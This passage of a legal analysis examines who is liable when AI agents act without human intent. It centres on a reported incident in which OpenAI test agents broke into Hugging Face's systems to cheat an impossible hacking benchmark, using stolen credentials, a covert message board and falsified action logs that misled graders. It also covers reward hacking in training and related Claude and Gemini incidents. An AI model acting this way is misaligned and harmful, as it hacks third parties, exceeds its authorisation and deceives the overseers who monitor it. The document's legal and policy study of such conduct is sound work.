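An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. Ninety-seven sought information about the grader or access to it, 89 sought solutions or records of other agents' attempts, and 21 expressed a wish to help other agents. Some agents ended their own runs, giving up any chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. None of the listed motives was to harm Hugging Face.

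Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The researchers found no agent that had concluded the attack was a proper part of the task. But they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts, so their finding is stronger evidence about those agents than about all 700.

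A few agents held back:

- One saw that another agent was probably behind some malicious uploads to Hugging Face, described this in its reasoning as malicious activity, and decided not to take part.
- One declined to use a key that could have restarted or deleted Hugging Face's machines, but continued to use other stolen credentials.
- One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and put the idea to the message board. Another agent vetoed it as a way of manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it.

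These exceptions show that the models had alternatives and could act on a limit when they recognised one. No agent alerted a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

If the agents had been people, their entry into Hugging Face's computers would count as purposeful, because it was their means of cheating the test. Two facts support this. The agent that had organised much of the cheating apparently lost interest in Hugging Face after others found no link between the company's systems and its own task. And OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were ones no model had ever solved, though these made up only 22% of the test (198 of 898 tasks). An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Part of this difference may be because agents stuck on unsolvable tasks had longer to find the board. Any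 damage to Hugging Face was a side effect, but the access matters most in hacking law.

### How far the transcripts can be trusted

An agent's written reasoning can leave out what really produced its actions, as the experiments with planted hints showed. That is less of a worry here than usual, because the reasoning is so incriminating. The record of the agents' actions can also be misleading, because the agents expected a grader to read it and developed ways to make it show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found such falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples the researchers found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

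This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's report, which says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two reports may be describing different logs, and a court would need to know which ones each covers before relying on either. The court would not have to depend on the transcripts alone, because OpenAI and Hugging Face compared their findings and the same stolen credentials appeared in both investigations.

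The investigators also delegated most of their reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI model that powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. They warn that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and that they might not have noticed if it had lied. They spot-checked what they could. At a trial, the side relying on the report would benefit from having people read a random sample of transcripts in full.

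The other 95% or so of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, so they couldn't rerun the situation with one fact changed, for example by telling the agents that nobody would read their transcripts. OpenAI has since stopped using the model but kept its weights in restricted storage. A court-appointed expert could still run that experiment if OpenAI also kept the complete inputs.

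### What training had rewarded

After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned a reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post, but its tools had no such function. It took control of the machine it was working on, changed the time and was also rewarded.

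OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing, and cheating in general, had increased during at least one of the training runs behind the research model. The agents had also learned to pass notes to each other through channels nobody had given them. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

These rewards don't show that OpenAI wanted its models to break out of anything, because the scoring rewarded a finished task and evidently missed how the agent had finished it. The company says it found these examples in retrospect, so they are also poor evidence of what anyone there knew in July. They do help explain the agents' behaviour, and they undermine any claim that it had no identifiable cause.

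Three facts weaken OpenAI's explanation that the incident resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them off course. ExploitGym had estimated that 30 to 40% of its target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way. OpenAI had deliberately trained the research model to be persistent. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen the agents' messages before the attack.

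If the three conditions are independent and each has a one in ten chance of arising, the chance of all three together is one in 1,000. But for a manager who knows that two are present, the chance is one in ten. Whether the combination was "unexpected" therefore depends on what people at OpenAI knew when they started the test.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

OpenAI describes three occasions before the attack on which its staff noticed something wrong.

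| Date | Who noticed | What they noticed | What they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no decision |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | Agents in an ExploitGym run probing the internal network and using a message board | That they did not have to stop the test |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Agents had gained administrator control of the internal software service | To take the service offline, repair it and resume testing on 7 July |

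The most damaging decision was the one on 27 June to let the test continue. By then a monitoring tool had raised an alarm, and people had traced it to the test and understood that the agents were using the software service to get into the network. If their messages show that they thought the agents might get out and attack somebody, a jury could call that recklessness. If they believed the activity could affect only OpenAI's own machines, it looks more like negligence. OpenAI's report does not explain their reasoning.

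The events of July are more favorable to OpenAI. Its staff paused tests, closed the weaknesses they had found, reported one to the software's maker, and restarted with a fresh copy of the service. Because they tried to fix the problem, it is not obvious that they disregarded the danger. But they had fixed only those weaknesses, the agents had already shown that they would look for others, and by 8 July agents were on the internet again.

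OpenAI adds that its leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or understand its significance, when they dealt with the July compromise. But the on-call staff had identified a message board on 27 June. As with the delivery robot company, the result depends on whether a court may combine what different employees knew.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also says that the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. American courts generally do not admit safety improvements made after an accident, such as this monitoring system, as proof of negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making them. A judge can admit them to show that a precaution was feasible if the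 defendant denies it.

The break-in was foreseeable under negligence law. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on injuries caused by AI agents, argues against letting developers escape liability because the exact path to the harm was new or obscure. Although the path here was extraordinarily complicated, OpenAI had put its agents in a closed environment to keep them from attacking outside computers, so it is difficult to say that nobody could have expected them to try. The main dispute is whether OpenAI's precautions were reasonable.

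### The federal hacking statute

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. Congress made the offence harder to prove in 1986, when it replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally". Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that Justice Department policy also requires prosecutors to show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

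A person can still be sent to prison or put on probation because of a program they wrote. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread itself across the early internet and disabled far more machines than he had expected. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that the government had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access but not that he intended the damage. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) mentions that some people have asked why OpenAI's case is different. It is different because Morris had written the methods of entry into his program, much as Coscia had specified when his orders would be cancelled, whereas OpenAI's staff had written instructions that limited each agent to one flaw in one practice program.

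Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested an exercise to a Senate hearing in the autumn. Take any of the long reports on the incident and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, Ohm said, "would read like a criminal indictment" containing a confession. That is a fair description of the transcripts. The substitution works so well because it supplies the one thing that is missing, a person who had the agents' state of mind:

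| What prosecutors must prove | If the agents had been employees | The staff who ran the test |
|---|---|---|
| They intended to access Hugging Face's computers | Yes, as a means of cheating the test | No sign that anyone did |
| They were aware of the facts that made the access unauthorised | Yes, in the transcripts examined | Apparently not until after the attack |

Even with the substitution, OpenAI itself would not automatically be guilty, because the employer rule applies only if the employee acted at least partly for the company's benefit. OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do, and the cheating could only have given it a false result.

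The federal appeals court that covers California considered a related question in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity makes a browser whose agent can shop for its users, and it kept letting the agent visit Amazon after Amazon objected. The court rejected a preliminary order against Perplexity. By Techdirt's account, it reasoned that a person, not the agent, does the "accessing" under the CFAA. It is still difficult to decide which person that is. A user who tells an agent to buy toilet paper on Amazon has at least chosen the website, whereas no one had chosen Hugging Face. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) concludes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in and that Congress may need to act.

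The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) thinks that prosecutors might also be able to use a part of the CFAA that has a recklessness standard. It considers recklessness plausible where a company disables safeguards and runs a highly capable model in an environment connected to outside networks. But the provision applies only to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would still have to find a person who intended to gain access.

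Above the Law, a legal news site, also doubts that the test was criminally reckless. It points out that removing safeguards is standard industry practice for measuring a model's hacking ability, and that OpenAI had tried to keep the models contained. This is a good argument about the test's design, but it doesn't address the decision to keep going on 27 June. In June the White House had ordered the Justice Department to prioritize cases against people who use AI agents to access data unlawfully, but that order can't change what the statute requires.

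California's hacking statute, section 502 of its Penal Code, is a little wider. It covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. OpenAI arguably caused the access by running the test, and knowledge is a lower requirement than purpose. But the person who caused the access must have known about it, and there is no evidence yet that anyone at OpenAI knew of it during the attack.

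### Similar incidents and the argument from repetition

After the July disclosure, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that Claude models had also entered the systems of three other organisations. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, states that by late September Anthropic had disclosed four such incidents and Google had confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies. Johnson lists Meta among the companies whose models have carried out such hacks.

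Some of the prompts in the Anthropic cases told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had left it connected to the real internet. A person in that position could truthfully say that they didn't know the facts that made the access unauthorised. If the models were employees, as in Ohm's exercise, some of Anthropic's would therefore have quite a good defence, whereas OpenAI's would have confessed.

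Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, told Johnson that the first company to have such an incident could say it had no idea its agents would do this. After the second, third or fourth, Kajunju argued, nobody can say that, and another break-in would be "at a minimum knowing".

This goes too far as a general rule. Knowing a chatbot's average error rate, for example, is different from knowing that a particular answer is false. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that was 80 out of 100 tests, a manager who launched another would be close to knowing that an agent would escape, but if it was 80 out of 100,000, the risk per test would be 0.08%. The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests there were and how similar they were.

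A repeat incident is much better evidence of recklessness than a first one. A developer that has read about the July attack is aware of a specific danger. It would need a good reason to give persistent agents an impossible hacking task with the same weak barriers and no one reading their reasoning. Kajunju's argument is also strongest against OpenAI itself if its staff knew of earlier cases. *Media Monitor* reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and a coding platform in May, and that OpenAI did not disclose this until outside researchers had found it. The date the company first learned of those episodes could be as important as anything in the transcripts.

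Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, said in Tucker (2026), *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, that a tiger's owner who leaves its cage unlocked is responsible for what it does, even if the owner did not intend it. He wasn't sure that the models were quite like tigers in unlocked cages. American tort law is stricter than his comparison suggests, since the keeper of a wild animal is usually liable even if the cage was locked.

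### Inquiries and lawsuits

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has chosen not to sue. The CFAA lets victims claim damages only for a violation of the statute, and it expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software. Governments and campaigners have brought cases instead, most of which do not rely on hacking laws.

In early August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to Sam Altman about a hacking intrusion that lasted several days, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). They told OpenAI to preserve all related materials and said that the company might have broken state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They also demanded that OpenAI stop the kind of testing that had led to the attack. Later that month Alabama issued a subpoena, citing a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" (Alabama Attorney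 General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). OpenAI, which later released a technical report, replied that it was carrying out a thorough review with outside advisers and would publish the findings, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

OpenAI had barriers and alarms, and the alarms went off, so "complete lack" is an exaggeration. The problem for OpenAI is that people responded to the alarms and the attack still happened.

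California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order the company to change its practices, pay civil penalties and give up profits from the practices he calls risky. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, neither of which requires proof that anyone meant to hack Hugging Face. California law also bars developers from arguing in their defense that the AI acted autonomously.

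Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the state was singling out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. The first part of his reply could count against OpenAI, because if every major laboratory knew that its agents might ignore their limits, then OpenAI knew too.

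Another November suit does treat the industry as a whole. The consumer group Public Citizen and three other organisations are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX under the same unfair competition law. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists further incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs' lawyers include Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which brought its own suit in September. The plaintiffs ask for an injunction, not damages. Like Florida in its ChatGPT suit, they quote executives' warnings that AI could end civilisation, but these warnings are weak evidence that anyone expected break-ins of this kind.

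California's complaint is more specific. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out. Staff who missed the signs were at most negligent, but staff who understood them and carried on may have been reckless. Bonta says OpenAI has answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. To prove that OpenAI ignored the signs, he will need the internal messages from 27 June, when the on-call staff decided the test could continue.

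## Laws and proposals that do without proof of intention

Prosecutors would struggle to charge anyone over the Hugging Face break-in because the main federal hacking law applies only to people who meant to gain access, and apparently nobody at OpenAI did. Legislators have dealt with unintended harm from AI in different ways. California has kept the usual requirements of fault but stopped companies from blaming the software. Texas has passed several bans that depend on intention. The European Union is making manufacturers pay for injuries from defective software, regardless of what anyone intended or knew.

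### California's ban on blaming the software

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Counsel Stack, *California § 1714.46*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The section is simple, but it does less than her description suggests.

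The argument that section 1714.46 bars has a basis in negligence law, where a stranger's deliberate act can sometimes release a careless person from liability. If a driver leaves the keys in a car and a thief takes it and runs somebody over, the driver may not be liable because the thief made his own decision. Without the section, a company might have argued that its AI agent's act released it from liability in the same way.

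But the section expressly allows evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The California Legislature clarified this in amendments in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. A developer can't argue to a jury that the agent made its own decision, but it can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected such a decision. Much the same evidence may support both arguments, but the second fails if the developer should have foreseen the danger, whereas the first might have worked even then.

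Plaintiffs still need a legal claim. Most will rely on the general duty of "ordinary care or skill", which the California Senate listed as existing law when it analysed the bill. They must prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused a foreseeable kind of harm. If the claim requires a state of mind, they must prove that too. For example, a public figure whom a chatbot defames in California must still show actual malice. The state relies on the section in its own suit over the break-in, but prosecutors can't use it in a criminal case.

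### Intention as the test in Texas

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on the same day. It forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to" encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. It also forbids developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Under the Act, a disparate impact, meaning worse results for one group, is not enough by itself to prove that intent.

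The ban on AI that infringes constitutional rights is narrower still, because it applies only if infringing them was the developer's or deployer's "sole intent". Businesses nearly always want to make money as well, so the ban would apply to few of them.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. The penalty can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. The Act also protects companies that discover a violation through their own testing, which encourages them to look for faults.

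The advantage of the Texas approach is that a developer who tries to build a safe system doesn't break the law because of one terrible answer. The drawback is that it barely covers systems that learn harmful behaviour from a reward for something else. If a company trains a chatbot to keep people talking and it ends up encouraging self-harm, the company has broken this law only if encouraging self-harm was one of its goals or a means to one, however obvious the danger was. Injured Texans can still bring an ordinary negligence or product claim, but they get no help from the Act.

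### Defect instead of fault in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive replaces the 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the old rules still govern earlier products.

The 1985 directive already held manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. The new directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect", and courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after it is sold.

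An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. With an opaque model this would often be hopeless, so the directive shifts some of the work to the manufacturer:

- If the claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
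- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court presumes the rest.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The defence reintroduces something like foreseeability, but it depends on what anyone could have discovered rather than what the manufacturer knew.

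The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial loss, and only individuals can claim. Neither the publisher in the Munich case against Google nor a company in Hugging Face's position could have used it. The European Commission proposed a second directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

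### A red light under the three laws

Suppose a company sells couriers an assistant that plans their routes and talks to them through an earpiece. The company trained it to maximise on-time deliveries. The assistant tells a courier who is running late that he can ignore a red light. He does, and his van hits a cyclist and breaks her hip. Nobody at the company wrote that advice or wanted the assistant to give it. But a month before the release, a tester had seen similar advice in 6 of 200 simulated late deliveries and reported it. The company released the assistant anyway.

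| Law | Who brings the case | What they must prove | What the tester's report adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | The cyclist | Carelessness, causation and a foreseeable kind of harm | Strong evidence that the company could foresee the danger |
| European Union | The cyclist | A defect, an injury and a causal link | It defeats the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Texas | The attorney general | That the company intended to encourage lawbreaking | It shows that the company knew about the advice, not that it wanted it |

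In California, the cyclist would have a good negligence case once she obtained the tester's report. If couriers make 10,000 late deliveries a day, a rate of 3% means about 300 such suggestions a day, so the company could hardly claim to be surprised. The company could blame the courier, though not the assistant. California makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If the jury put 40% of the fault on the company and valued her pain and suffering at $500,000, the company would owe $200,000 of that amount.

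In the EU, fault is irrelevant, so the cyclist would not need the report to prove that the company was at fault. She would need evidence of what the assistant said. If a court ordered the company to produce the log and it refused, the court would presume a defect. The courier could testify that he had followed the advice. His share of the blame would not reduce what the company owed her, although the company could try to recover some of that money from him.

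The Texas case would probably fail on these facts. Running a red light is a minor crime there, so the Act covers this kind of advice, but the lawbreaking was a side effect of training the assistant to be punctual. The result would change if a manager had read the report and replied that the company should leave the behaviour alone because it was winning customers, since breaking the law would then have been a means to faster deliveries. The penalty would still go to the state, and the cyclist would have to bring her own negligence claim.

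### The proposals in Congress and Florida

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties for hacking by AI agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote that they had introduced the bill, but a day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, described it as a plan.

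Accounts of the bill also differ on the degree of fault it requires. Hawley said it would make AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, describes a lower standard for developers, who would be liable if they had not installed reasonable safeguards and knew, or should have known, that their agent could hack.

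Under this negligence standard, prosecutors in a case like the Hugging Face break-in would not have to prove that a person intended the access. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it clearly knew they might be able to. The trial would therefore be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. A recklessness standard would still require evidence that somebody understood the risk and accepted it.

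The rule for operators is harder to interpret. According to 葉, an operator is liable for knowing that an agent will "recklessly" cause damage by hacking, so a court would first have to decide what recklessness means for software. Congress could avoid the problem by requiring the operator, rather than the agent, to be reckless.

Paul Ohm, the law professor who had compared the agents to employees, told the senators that developers and deployers should face strict liability if an AI-related cyberattack causes death or serious injury. Two other bills in Congress also do without proof of intention. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary, that bill would let individuals and attorneys general sue AI developers under product liability law, for example over a defective design or a failure to warn. The CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would remove some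 of the obstacles that third parties face when they sue a developer, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The injured cyclist is such a third party, since she never used the assistant.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) reports that the proposal targets companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings. The penalties include fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in the state.

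"Practical control" would help identify the right defendant when several companies have contributed to a product. But it is not a form of fault, because a careful company controls its chatbot as much as a reckless one does. The Florida legislature would also have to define when a chatbot takes part in a crime. Ordinarily, a person who helps a criminal is an accomplice only if they intend to help or, in some states, if they know they are helping. If the legislature applied that test to the chatbot, prosecutors would again have to prove intention or knowledge, which would be harder to prove for a chatbot than for a person.

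### Scholars on intention without a mind

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, warned that opaque AI would defeat legal tests of intent. Some of these tests concern whether a person wanted a forbidden result, such as a manipulated price. Others concern the reasons for a decision. A third kind keeps a claim out of court unless the claimant can prove intent, as in claims of unconstitutional discrimination by the government. Each may fail if the person who used the AI could not predict its decisions and nobody can work out why it made them.

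Under the Texas ban on discrimination, a case could fail for lack of proof of intention. A landlord might buy a program to screen tenants and ask only for ones who would pay the rent, but the program might reject qualified black applicants twice as often as white ones. It gives a score without an explanation, and the Act doesn't allow unequal results alone to prove intention. The case would fail unless the attorney general found evidence, such as a message, that the landlord wanted this outcome.

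Bathaee's claim that an AI's reasons may be impossible to recover is less convincing now than it was in 2018. Experts can rerun a model with one fact changed, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face left pages of incriminating reasoning. But this evidence is mostly about the system's aims, and Bathaee is still right that little follows from those aims about what the developer intended.

Bathaee rejects strict liability because a company that cannot foresee what its AI will do cannot take precautions or decide how much financial risk to accept. But Bathaee overlooks the company's choice of whether to sell the product at all. Suppose a delivery robot earns its maker $800,000 a year and causes injuries worth $1 million a year through errors that nobody can predict or prevent. Under negligence law, the maker owes nothing and keeps selling the robot. Under strict liability, it loses $200,000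 a year and has a good reason to stop.

Bathaee prefers a sliding scale. If a person makes the decision with some help from AI, the usual tests of intent would apply. If the AI acts autonomously, liability would depend on how transparent it is, what limits its makers or users placed on it, and how closely they monitored it. By that measure, OpenAI put limits on its test agents but did too little to monitor them. The scale is sensible, but it is closer to a detailed version of negligence than to a new test of intent.

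Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way that people do, so a company might avoid liability that depends on intention by replacing an employee with a program. They would hold the people and companies behind the program to objective standards. The law could require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that these people and companies intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do.

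The presumption would face legal obstacles in a criminal court. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that a judge may not tell jurors that the law presumes a person intends the ordinary consequences of his voluntary acts, because the instruction could have relieved the prosecution of its burden of proving intent. In England, the House of Lords adopted an objective test of intention in *DPP v Smith* (1960), after a driver had killed a policeman who was clinging to his car, but Parliament abolished the test in 1967. Ayres and Balkin's argument is therefore much stronger for compensation than for punishment.

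They apply this approach to defamation, among other things. The actual malice rule exists so that people will not be afraid to discuss public affairs, and a program cannot be afraid. They would treat a chatbot's false accusation as a product defect and expect its makers to take steps such as filtering. But a developer afraid of having to pay for every false statement might stop its chatbot from discussing politicians at all, and readers would lose true information along with the false. A standard of reasonable care reduces this danger, though it would not necessarily have helped Mark Walters, who lost on negligence as well.

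Gervais and Nay think the law already depends less on people's mental states than Ayres and Balkin suppose. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to it because his words and conduct would have led a reasonable person to think he was serious. Gervais and Nay would similarly let courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people behind the system.

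The two approaches usually lead to the same defendant, but the choice between them can affect how much the victim receives. American liability insurance, for instance, typically excludes injuries the policyholder intended. If a court treated the assistant's "intention" to break traffic laws as its maker's own, the insurer might refuse to pay, and the cyclist could end up with less than if the court had found the company negligent. Gervais and Nay's purpose-by-purpose approach lets a court take this into account, but it makes the result harder to predict.

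In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch consider convicting the AI itself, the most radical option. They focus on cases where an AI does something that would be a crime for a person, such as buying illegal drugs, and no human is criminally responsible. They answer the usual objection, that software has no guilty mind, by pointing out that the law already punishes companies, which have no minds either, and recognises some crimes of strict liability. A conviction could express public condemnation and deter developers who would not want to lose a valuable system.

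They nevertheless conclude that punishing AI is not justified, because it would require radical changes to the law and could be costly, while more modest reforms would achieve much of the same effect. These reforms include new offences for people who negligently design, test or operate AI, and wider civil liability. Their conclusion looks right in light of the break-in. OpenAI withdrew the research model behind most of the attack without a trial, and convicting the model would have added little except a chance for the company to say that the guilty party had been punished.

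### Choosing harm and risking it

The main objection to objective standards is that they ignore the moral difference between unintended and deliberate harm, which nearly everyone recognises. "Even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked," Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *The Common Law* (1881). A developer who overlooks a fault and one who builds a chatbot to ruin people may cause the same injury, and under the EU directive they would owe the same compensation. The court would find the product defective without deciding whether anyone had meant it to hurt people.

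Doing without proof of intention matters little for compensation. The cyclist's hip costs the same to treat whether the company was careless or malicious, and civil law has never made ordinary compensation depend on malice. The difference matters for blame and punishment, which courts can deal with separately, as the jury in the Autopilot case did with punitive damages. An objective standard for the software also doesn't conceal a choice that the software made. The choice that matters morally is the developer's, and claimants who want punitive damages can still try to prove it.

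The objection is stronger as a point about evidence. If a claimant can win by proving a defect, she has little reason to spend years fighting for the company's internal messages, and the company has good reason to settle before anyone reads them. A manager who knowingly left dangerous behaviour in a product might never have to explain that decision. Regulators and prosecutors who can demand documents would have to uncover it, and they investigate far fewer cases than private lawyers do.

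The objection is strongest against criminal penalties for negligence. According to 葉, Murphy has said that executives could go to prison if their companies' agents cause damage by hacking. If an executive could be imprisoned because they should have known about a weakness, the law would punish people who overlooked a danger as well as those who saw it and went ahead. Congress could require a gross departure from reasonable care, as the *Model Penal Code* does, or it could hold developers financially liable for negligence and reserve prison for those who were at least reckless.
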